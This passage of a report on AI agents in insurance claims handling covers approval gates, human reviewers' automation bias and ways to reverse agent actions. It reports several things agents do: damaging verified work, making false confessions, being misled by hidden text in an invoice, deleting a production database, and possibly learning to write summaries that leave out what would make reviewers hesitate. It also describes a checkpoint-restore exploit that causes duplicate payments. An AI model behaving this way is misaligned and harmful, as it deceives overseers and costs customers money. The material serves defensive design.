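Across fourteen models tested in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the share of runs in which the model damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Claude Opus 5 did so in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of those it had already cited the evidence that supported the work.

Mao and colleagues then tried three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each running in four different agent programs:

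| Remedy | Runs with damage | Runs with a false confession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 39.4% |
| An instruction to require new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work | 13.2% | 17.3% |
| A gate on irreversible actions | 11.9% | 23.1% |
| The same gate, active only after signs of a false confession or ignored evidence | 10.8% | 18.5% |

The gate on irreversible actions cut over-correction by about 72%, but left more false confessions than the other two remedies. This makes sense because the gate blocks the tool call but does little to change what the agent believes. An insurer would probably accept that trade-off, since an agent that wrongly apologises in its notes does less harm than one that sends €12,000 to a stranger. But if the apology goes out in a letter, a customer could use it against the insurer in court.

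This test doesn't isolate the effect of human approval. The gate opened if the user confirmed the action again or if the agent cited new evidence, so an action could pass without a person approving it. Every complaint was also false, so a gate that blocked all corrections would have scored perfectly. Mao and colleagues leave justified complaints to later work, but an insurer needs its agent to correct real mistakes too.

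The instruction did almost as well as the gate, which is a good reason to use it alongside the gate but not in place of it. The complaints were fixed in advance, and nobody rewrote them to get around the instruction. An insurer's agent may face someone who rewrites a complaint for that purpose, and it may lose the instruction when its software compacts a long file.

### Signed payment mandates

A bank or a shop can't verify an approval given through a gate inside the insurer's own systems, so payment companies are working on approvals that outsiders can check. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, the user approves a purchase by signing a *mandate*, a digital record of what the agent may buy. A user who is present signs the exact basket and price. If the agent is to buy something later, the user signs limits in advance, such as a product and a maximum price.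 Visa and Mastercard have launched their own schemes for agents that shop.

These schemes serve shoppers, so an insurer couldn't adopt one unchanged for payouts, but it could borrow the idea. A handler would sign "€4,000 to this account for this claim", and the payment system would reject any payment that didn't match. This would fill a gap, because none of the ten systems that Kodathala and colleagues examined produces an approval record that an outsider can verify.

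Advance mandates need tighter limits than a maximum price. Kodathala and colleagues' design fixes every detail of the action except those the user has explicitly left open within a stated range. It also limits how often and for how long the agent can use the mandate. Without these limits, an attacker could get around the maximum price by splitting a large payment into small ones.

### A gate for the insurance agent

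The table applies these rules to the insurer in the kitchen example. The amounts are illustrative.

| Action | Alone or on hold? | Who approves | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read documents, look up the policy, take notes | Alone | Nobody | – |
| Change the estimate in a file that keeps old versions | Alone, with a notice to the handler | Nobody | – |
| Confirm receipt in a letter with fixed wording | Alone | A manager, once, for the wording | – |
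| Ask the claimant for more documents | Alone the first time, then on hold | Claims handler | Goes to a supervisor |
| Pay less than €1,000 to the account in the policy record | Alone, within a daily budget for all claims | Nobody | – |
| Pay €1,000 to €5,000 to that account | On hold | Claims handler | Goes to a supervisor after one working day |
| Pay more than €5,000 | On hold | Handler and supervisor | Goes to the head of claims |
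| Pay a different account, or change a customer's bank details | On hold | An employee who phones the customer on the number already on file | No change; the handler contacts the customer |
| Refuse or reduce a claim | On hold | A handler with authority to decide the other way | The letter stays unsent and a supervisor takes the case |
| Send documents from the claim file to an outsider | On hold | A handler who has opened the attachments | The documents stay put |
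| Anything the rules don't recognise | On hold | Supervisor | The action doesn't happen |

The kitchen claim would wait for a handler whether the agent proposed to pay it or refuse it. A €600 claim would wait only if the agent proposed to refuse or reduce it, or to pay an unfamiliar account. Small false claims would therefore still get through, up to the daily budget. The insurer could lower the €1,000 threshold to catch more of them, but handlers would then have more requests to read and less time for each.

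## How well human reviewers catch an agent's errors

Human approval protects the insurer and its customers only if the reviewer notices the agent's errors. In several recent experiments, reviewers missed at least half of the errors, often while feeling confident. They do better when they have enough time and can check the agent's sources. An insurer can therefore improve its reviews, but it has to measure reviewers' performance to know whether the reviews work.

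### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice, for example by approving a refusal based on an exclusion that doesn't apply. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks something the system didn't flag, such as a bank account that changed last week.

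Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct readings when the AI was right | Correct readings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
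| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the cases that the AI got wrong. The researchers made up the AI's ratings and chose its error rate, so the figures don't show how often radiologists miss a real product's mistakes.

Wrong advice from people misleads reviewers too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the participants less accurate whichever label it had. So an insurer probably wouldn't gain much by having a junior handler sign the agent's recommendation before a senior one sees it.

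Training doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians whose ChatGPT answers contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free answers. The trial couldn't show whether they did worse than they would have without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level, although correct advice helped a great deal.

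*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among pathology experts, who made their own estimate before they saw the AI's. In 560 assessments, they gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the experts must have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice. The AI led them to correct a mistake of their own slightly less often, 29 times.

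### Approval fatigue

People who get too many requests may stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue* and reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. But when the agent presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them.

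The contrast could mean that people think harder about a plan than about the fortieth small command, or just that plans are more often a matter of taste. A high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of carelessness. If 99% of an agent's proposals are right, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence because every tester saw a dangerous command that they should have refused. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. However, Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code.

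By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. That may be a sensible way to supervise programming, where people can usually restore an earlier version of a file. It works badly for bank transfers, because the money may have left the account before anyone interrupts.

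### Errors without a warning sign

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two it passed the check but had a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

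The reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code rather than reviewing it more carefully.

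Programming skill helped reviewers resolve silent defects. Beginners resolved 17% of them and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An insurer should therefore probably choose reviewers who know claims well, even if they have hardly used AI.

A wrong refusal of the kitchen claim would resemble a silent defect. The letter would read well, the exclusion it cites would exist, and every field in the form would be filled in. To find the mistake, the handler would have to compare the plumber's notes with the photographs, and nothing would indicate that this claim needed that check.

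### When the misled agent writes the summary

Untrusted input makes review harder because the agent that an attacker has misled often writes the summary that the reviewer reads. If hidden text in an invoice makes an insurer's agent record a slow leak as a burst pipe, the agent's summary lists a burst pipe, a valid policy and a payment of €4,000. The claims handler confirms that the policy covers burst pipes and approves the payment. The only sign of the error is in the plumber's remarks, on a page the handler had no reason to open.

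Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed reviewers relying on an agent's account even though nobody had attacked the agent. They ran three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In another, the agent couldn't find an aquarium's youth price, so in six runs it estimated one. Three of the six users noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

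The second study compared ways of summarising a finished task. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognised 39% of the wrong results as wrong. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%. The two formats were tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A reviewer of the kitchen claim could make the same mistake, because the agent's steps (read the invoice, look up the policy, calculate the payment) would look reasonable even if the result was wrong.

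For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list into a full review screen and linked each item to the evidence. Participants were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% on the ordinary screen, but with only 12 people that difference is too small to mean much. They found errors faster on the new screen, but when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 on the ordinary screen. An insurer that asked its handlers whether they liked a new screen could easily mistake this confidence for better review.

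Automated reviewers have a similar weakness. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's comments or the results of its calls. Anthropic left out the comments so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action. When it included the comments and results, the classifier did worse on a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A claims handler needs more information than the classifier gets, including the invoice, but could read the documents before the agent's summary.

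Nannini and colleagues also list the risk that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could lead an agent to evade oversight. For example, if an insurer rewarded its agent whenever a handler approved a proposal, the agent might learn to write summaries that leave out whatever makes handlers hesitate.

### A day of reviews

Suppose a handler reviews 200 of the agent's cases a day and spends two minutes on each. That takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, which leaves hardly any time to phone a repair firm. If 1% of the cases are wrong, the handler sees two wrong cases a day. If the handler catches half of them, one wrong case gets through every day, or about 250 in a working year.

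Reviewing the same 200 cases more thoroughly, at ten minutes each, would take more than 33 hours and require five handlers. The insurer could instead have two people review each case separately. If each missed half of the errors and their misses were independent, only a quarter of the errors would go undetected. But both would probably miss the same convincing forgeries, so the share would be higher.

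The handler also sees 198 correct cases a day. If the handler mistakenly stops 2% of those, about four correct cases are stopped along with the one real error, so four out of five stopped cases turn out to be fine. A handler who keeps hearing this from a supervisor has a good reason to stop fewer cases, and will then catch fewer errors.

### Whether oversight makes flawed systems acceptable

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms without fixing them, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the person overseeing the algorithm. Vendors and agencies can also avoid responsibility when the algorithm harms someone. Green would instead make agencies justify the use of an algorithm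 in advance and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and would let the public review and reject the plan.

A reviewer can become what the legal scholar Melanie Fink calls a "liability sponge", taking the blame for a mistake they had little chance of preventing. If the agent wrongly refuses the kitchen claim, the insurer can produce an accurate record that a named handler approved the refusal, even though the insurer decided that the handler would have two minutes to review it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an illusion of human control when people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means. In a 2025 paper on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also treats a person's mere presence as an insufficient safeguard.

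The experiments may make reviewers look worse than they are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts on tasks that matched their jobs, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. This is a fair criticism of much of the older research, but it doesn't explain the results of Dratsch and colleagues, whose participants were radiologists reading mammograms.

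Field evidence is more encouraging. *Better Together?* (2025) reports an experiment covering 4,681 child protection cases, in which social workers had minutes to decide which reported families to investigate. Letting them consult an algorithm for a random set of families made decisions more efficient and more equitable. This shows that people can do better with an algorithm than without one, but not necessarily that they catch its errors. Similarly, *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which accurate chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions.

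*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs, in a trial with real patients, that doctors had simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. A statistical test could barely distinguish their notes from those of doctors who hadn't received the chatbot's help. This suggests that the doctors kept thinking for themselves, but it doesn't show how they would have handled a wrong assessment.

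These replies don't really refute Green's argument, which doesn't depend on reviewers being useless. A handler who catches half of the agent's wrong decisions halves the number that get through, which is worth paying for. But if an agent would be too dangerous to use without review, the insurer needs to know how much danger remains with review, and it can't learn that from a promise that a person will look at every case.

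### Making reviewers better

The most obvious remedy is to let reviewers check the sources themselves. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that physicians diagnosed radiology cases more accurately when a model explained its reasoning step by step than when it gave only an answer. For the kitchen claim, the screen could show the agent's entry "burst pipe" next to the plumber's words, which would expose a misreading but not a forged invoice.

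The insurer can also have handlers record their own decision before they see the agent's. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this reduces over-reliance. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested both orders with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who wrote down their own first scored 82%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Both groups beat the 75% that physicians scored without AI. The trial was a poor test of whether deciding first protects people from bad advice, because the AI did very well on its own and the researchers planted no errors in its advice.

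In the trial group where physicians decided first, the AI received their answers along with the case and seemed to lean towards them, although it was instructed to work independently. An insurer should therefore not show the handler's decision to the agent, or the agent's to the handler, until both are final. A handler who decides first also has to do the whole job, so this approach makes most sense for large payments and a sample of the rest.

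A warning from other models may help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial doesn't show which of the two additions helped. If a claim included a good forgery, the light might well be green, because the three models' ratings would be based on the same false document.

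Planted test errors can keep reviewers alert. Airports do this by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays that security staff check. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came right after one with a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that the effect of a warning fades quickly, though 11 tasks is a very small sample. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen their results, although practice could explain some of that. If the insurer plants test cases, it must make sure that approving one can't send a real letter or payment.

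The testers did worse after 50 requests, which gives some support for limiting workloads. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts under time pressure didn't accept wrong advice more often, but when they did accept it, their estimates were further off. A limit on cases per handler creates a queue unless the insurer hires more people or sends fewer harmless actions to review. Sending fewer is usually better, because handlers who don't have to approve receipts have more time for refusals.

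Reviewers also need to be able to refuse without being punished. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure how many cases people complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. An insurer that lets a handler approve with one click but requires a written paragraph to refuse is therefore encouraging approvals. It could ask for one sentence of reasons for either decision. The experiment varied effort, not punishment, so the evidence for protecting reviewers' careers is only indirect.

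### Measuring review

The basic measure is the catch rate, the share of the agent's wrong proposals that reviewers stop. It is hard to calculate from ordinary work because the insurer learns mainly about the errors that someone caught. A handler who stops one wrong proposal a day might be catching every error or only one in ten.

An insurer can estimate how many errors its handlers catch by planting some, because it then knows how many there were to find. A precise estimate requires a fairly large number of planted errors. If a handler catches 10 of 20 in a month, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. With 125 out of 250 over a year, the range narrows to about 44% to 56%. A department reviews more planted errors than one handler does in the same period, so the insurer can judge the department sooner. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a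 handler who catches a missing signature may still miss a forged invoice.

An experienced handler can also redo a sample of approved cases from scratch. This finds errors that nobody thought to plant, but it is slow. In the example with 200 cases a day, about one approved case in 200 is wrong, so the second handler would have to redo roughly a full day's cases to find one error.

Approval rates and review times are easier to collect. A two-second approval is good evidence that nobody read the file, but a ten-minute approval could still be wrong. Agreement between a reviewer and an AI, such as the physicians' agreement rates in Utah's prescription trial, is also ambiguous, because the AI may be good or the reviewer may be deferring to it. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements and heart rates, and neither reliably showed who had caught a defect.

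Insurers should compare agents by how much human review they need as well as by accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. An insurer that looked only at accuracy could pick the first and need about a third more review.

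*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most published experiments use artificial tasks and indirect measures. Few include claims handlers. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. For small payments, an insurer could test this directly by having a handler review a random half, letting the agent pay the rest alone, and comparing the losses a few months later. It couldn't fairly do the same with refusals, because policyholders in the unreviewed half would be harmed if the agent wrongly refused their claims.

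## Building systems so that an agent's actions can be reversed

Reviewers miss errors, so an insurer will sometimes have to reverse its agent's actions. How much it can reverse depends mostly on choices it made before the agent acted, such as whether payments go out immediately or the next morning. Few researchers have worked on this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and keep a memory, found that only 27 of 435 publications included a way to roll back an agent's work.

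### Eight ways to keep an action recoverable

| Method | What it restores | For how long | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Everything, because nothing has gone out | Until someone sends it | Nothing outside the insurer |
| Dry run (a simulated action) | Nothing, but it shows some errors in advance | Until the real data change | Any effect the simulation omits |
| Delayed execution | Everything, if someone cancels in time | The length of the hold | The wait |
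| Soft deletion | The deleted record | Until the software empties the bin | Decisions people made while the record was missing |
| Snapshot | The insurer's own data at one moment | As long as the insurer keeps the copy | Later changes and all outside effects |
| Provisional decision | The part that is still open | Until the decision becomes final | Money already paid and plans the customer has made |
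| Spending limit | Nothing, but it caps the loss | Until the limit resets | Every payment below the limit |
| Short-lived permission | Nothing, but it stops further actions | From the moment it expires | Everything the agent did before then |

A draft protects the policyholder only if the agent has no tool for sending letters, because an agent that can send them may skip the draft. A dry run of a payment might show that the account number doesn't match the name, but it wouldn't detect a forged invoice.

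Soft deletion hides a record instead of destroying it. This can conflict with privacy law if a customer asks the insurer to erase her medical letter and the insurer still has it a year later. The insurer therefore needs a fixed date for permanently deleting hidden records.

*Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, requires software to save the current state before any destructive action. It guarantees this only for systems the deployer controls, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside them. The agent's login must not have permission to delete the saved copy. PocketOS had backups, but they were on the volume that the agent deleted.

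Short-lived permissions would have helped PocketOS if the forgotten token had expired before the agent found it. But the deletion took nine seconds, so a token that lasts ten minutes is still dangerous if it can delete a database. The insurer should also restrict each token to one claim and one type of action.

### Holding outside effects until the end

Several designs make an agent finish its work before anything leaves the deployer's systems. They borrow the *transaction* from databases, a group of changes that the software either completes as a whole or discards. *Cordon* (2026) states the condition for completing an agent's transaction *T* like this:

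commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

The transaction must be valid under the current constraints *C*, which are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the organisation's policy. The outside effects *E* must still be waiting, and the software must be able to restore the local state, *W* and *D*. For the kitchen claim, the payment and the letter would wait in a queue until the agent finishes. If a check then finds the same photographs in an earlier claim, the software discards the payment and letter before they reach the policyholder and restores the claim file. Once the software has released the payment, *Cordon* offers only an audit trail or compensation.

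*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that work at the same time. Its software also waits until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. If one agent is ready to pay the claim while another is still processing the policyholder's change of bank, the payment waits for the new account number. In their tests, this stopped irreversible actions from being carried out too early, provided that the software had classified them correctly. This condition matters because developers' labels disagreed with Waghmare and Sufi's for about a quarter of tools.

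### Sagas

Sometimes the insurer can't hold every action until the end. It may have to tell the policyholder, days before paying, that it has accepted the claim. If the claim then fails, the insurer can only compensate for that message, for example by sending a correction.

Database researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents. A database normally locks the records a transaction uses until the transaction ends, so that nobody sees half-finished work. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) points out that some transactions, such as processing an insurance claim, last for hours or days. Locking the records that long would hold up everyone else who needs them.

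Their solution, the *saga*, splits the long task into short transactions *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which finishes and releases its locks. Nearly every step *T*ᵢ comes with a compensating transaction *C*ᵢ. The system guarantees that one of two things happens:

- *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ
- *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

Either every step succeeds, or the software compensates for the *j* completed steps in reverse order.

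Compensation reverses one action while keeping changes made since, which restoring a backup would erase. Suppose a flight has 40 reserved seats, a saga reserves one more, and then another customer reserves one, making 42. To cancel the saga's seat, the software must subtract one, leaving 41. Writing back the old figure of 40 would lose the other customer's reservation, just as restoring an old claim file loses a colleague's edit.

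*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* states that compensation guarantees only that the database is consistent afterwards, which may not be the state it would have reached if the transaction had never happened. For example, if a booking fills a flight for an hour and another customer books with a different airline in that time, cancelling the first booking doesn't bring that customer back.

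A compensating step can itself fail, for example because of a programming error, and the saga then can't finish or be undone. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping a second version of the step, written differently, or having a programmer repair the step while the saga waits. They admit that relying on a programmer isn't elegant, but it is practical because the waiting saga locks no records.

### Unwinding the kitchen claim

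Suppose the insurer runs the €4,000 claim as a saga with four steps:

| Step | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve the claim | Withdraw the approval | A record of both decisions |
| 2. Reserve €4,000 in the claims budget | Release the money | Delays to other claims while the budget looked spent |
| 3. Notify the policyholder | Send a correction | Whatever she did after the first message |
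| 4. Pay | Ask for the money back | Whatever the recipient doesn't return |

Just before step 4, a check finds the policyholder's photographs in another customer's claim, and the payment software blocks the payment. To unwind the saga, the software sends her a correction, releases the €4,000 and withdraws the approval. The insurer's records are in order again. But if the match was a mistake and she is honest, she may already have hired a builder because of the first message. The insurer might even be legally bound by that message.

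Unwinding would be the wrong response if the bank had rejected the payment because of a mistyped account number, since the policyholder would receive a message withdrawing her approved claim. The insurer should ask for the correct number and try again, which Garcia-Molina and Salem call *forward recovery*. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which failures should cancel the claim and which should only pause it.

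The insurer can also avoid the most awkward compensating action by paying before it notifies her. If the payment fails, she hasn't been promised anything. If the notification fails, the software can send it again, so it never has to reverse the payment.

Even in this better order, the saga can't recover from the most important mistakes, because it only handles failures that the software detects while the task is still running. If the insurer learns three weeks later that the invoice was forged, every step has already succeeded, and no failure has triggered the compensating steps. The insurer has to ask for the money back from someone who has probably spent it.

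How far an action can be reversed depends on its type, as Garcia-Molina and Salem's examples show. The sender of a mistaken letter can send a second one to explain, and someone who has printed a cheque can ask the bank to stop payment, but nobody can take back a missile after firing it. An insurer that replaces posted cheques with instant transfers therefore gives up the few days in which it could have stopped a bad payment.

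They also recommend recording temporary amounts in the database, and mention pending insurance claims as a possible use. Step 2 records the €4,000 this way. If the agent took the money out of the budget and recorded it only in its notes, an auditor who added up the accounts before step 4 would find €4,000 missing.

### SagaLLM and STRATUS

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. In its main example, agents book flights, hotels and a train for a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. If the Cologne hotel turns out to be full, the basic saga rule is to cancel the train, then the Berlin hotel and then the outbound flight, paying any fees that apply. SagaLLM also records which bookings depend on each other, so the agents need to replan only the affected part of the trip.

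To cancel a booking, an agent needs details that the model may have lost by then, just as Yue's email agent lost her instruction to wait. SagaLLM stores the booking references, prices and cancellation deadlines outside the model. To reverse a decision, a claims agent would similarly need the payment reference and the exact wording of the letter it sent.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning problems, which are weak evidence about compensation because revising a plan doesn't show that an agent can, for example, get a refund from a hotel. In one problem, a family has to replan Thanksgiving dinner because a flight is three hours late. Claude 3.7 alone produced a plan that left the oven unattended and made dinner half an hour late. SagaLLM addresses this by returning to a saved schedule and checking the constraints again.

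Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested undo more directly, with agents that repair failing cloud systems. STRATUS measures how badly a system in state *s* is doing with a severity score:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

Here |*A*| is the number of alerts, |*V*| the number of broken service agreements and |*L*| the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* are positive. The agent saves the current state, runs at most 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity has gone up, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. STRATUS rejects commands that it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also tries commands as dry runs where possible.

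Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems when it could undo a failed attempt before retrying. It solved three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt. This suggests that undoing matters a great deal when an agent works by trial and error, although 13 problems is a small sample. The version with undo took an average of 812 seconds and cost $0.88 per problem, compared with 73 seconds and $0.16 for a single attempt.

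An insurer would struggle to copy this success because a wrong payment raises no alert. If the agent paid a forged invoice, every measure of the system's health would stay the same, so nothing would trigger a reversal.

An undo can also come too late for people outside the system. In one of Chen and colleagues' illustrations, a failed repair raises the severity from 15 to 30 before STRATUS brings it back to 15. The other agents never see the worse state, but customers who tried to use the service in the meantime presumably would. Similarly, if a claims agent briefly posted a refusal on the insurer's website, the policyholder could read it before it was undone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is hard when a system interacts with the outside world.

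### POLAR

STRATUS checks the result of an action before deciding whether to undo it. *POLAR*, from October 2026, instead looks for a way to undo the action before the agent takes it. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down how its effects could be undone, using five kinds of relation. The examples come from insurance.

| Relation | Meaning | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
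| Inverse | Another tool exactly reverses the effect | *w* | Adding a flag that another tool removes |
| Bounded reversibility | Reversal works while a condition holds | *w* if it holds, otherwise 0 | A surveyor's visit that is free to cancel until noon |
| Compensation | Another tool offsets the effect at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) | A visit with a cancellation fee |
| Irreversible consumption | The action uses something up for good | 0 | Destroying the only sample of a damaged pipe |
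| External side effect | The effect leaves the system | 0 | Sending a refusal letter |

The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, expresses how confident the person is in the entry. The person sets the loss in advance for each kind of cost. If *w* is 0.95 and the loss is 0.1, for example, the surveyor's visit scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855.

When the agent proposes a call, POLAR checks the current records and searches for a complete sequence π of undo steps *u*. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

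φ(π) = min φ(*u*), over all steps *u* in π

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Using the minimum step score makes sense because one irreversible step is enough to prevent recovery. If POLAR used the average, nine perfectly reversible steps and one refusal letter would score 0.90 and pass. But the minimum doesn't reflect how costs add up, so ten cancellation fees score the same as one.

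The search only finds a way back according to the handwritten list. It doesn't carry out the undo steps or simulate the state after the action, so a mistake in the list could let through an action that nobody can undo.

*POLAR* tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with 150 attempted runs for each combination. The table shows how much each model's average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed with POLAR.

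| Model | Airline | Telecoms | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.182 | +0.053 | +0.029 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.111 | +0.038 | −0.100 |
| Nemotron 9B | +0.110 | −0.053 | −0.033 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | +0.109 | 0.000 | −0.026 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.073 | +0.020 | −0.242 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.119 | −0.060 | −0.209 |

Rewards rose in eight of the 18 combinations, and the large gains were all for weaker models on airline tasks. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3.5 27B, the two models that did best on airline tasks without POLAR, earned lower rewards with it in five of their six combinations. All six models are much weaker than the best current ones, so a company using a leading model might well see lower rewards too.

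The airline gains may have little to do with finding ways to reverse actions. In a separate test with Qwen3 8B, one version of POLAR recognised only exact inverses. The airline list contains none, so this version refused almost every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, about as much as with the full version (0.080). A weak agent that makes many wrong changes can apparently score better just by making fewer of them.

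Task reward also doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. It measures whether the agent did what the benchmark required, and nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless. In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may legitimately request. A refused return might count as safe under POLAR's rules, but it still leaves the customer with an item they don't want.

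An insurer that used POLAR's strict rule could never pay or refuse a claim automatically, because payments and letters both leave its systems and score 0. The score would be more useful for deciding which actions go to a claims handler. POLAR also has a mode that asks for confirmation instead of refusing the action, but *POLAR* reports no verified results for it. That mode looks for the confirmation in the user's messages, and in a chat about a claim the user is the claimant, who would want the payment approved.

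### Restoring the agent's memory but not the outside world

Many agent programs can return an agent to an earlier checkpoint after a crash. Zhai and colleagues point out that software can always roll back an agent's memory by cutting its text short, but can only partly undo the agent's effects on the world. An agent restored to a point before it made a payment has no record of the payment and may make it again.

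*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how someone could exploit this. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent generates a unique reference number, makes the transfer and then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays again with a new reference number. The bank uses these numbers to recognise repeated requests, so it treats this as a separate payment and Bob gets $1,000 in total.

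Ordinary programs usually avoid the problem by retrying with an identical request. A language model writes the request again for each retry, and small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output even at the most predictable setting.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, an agent with a simulated bank made a duplicate payment in all ten trials where the software restored a checkpoint, and in none of the ten without a restore. The trials used one model and placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so they show that the failure is easy to produce, but not how common it is. But Zheng and colleagues found complaints about repeated or leftover effects, including duplicate emails and card charges, for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

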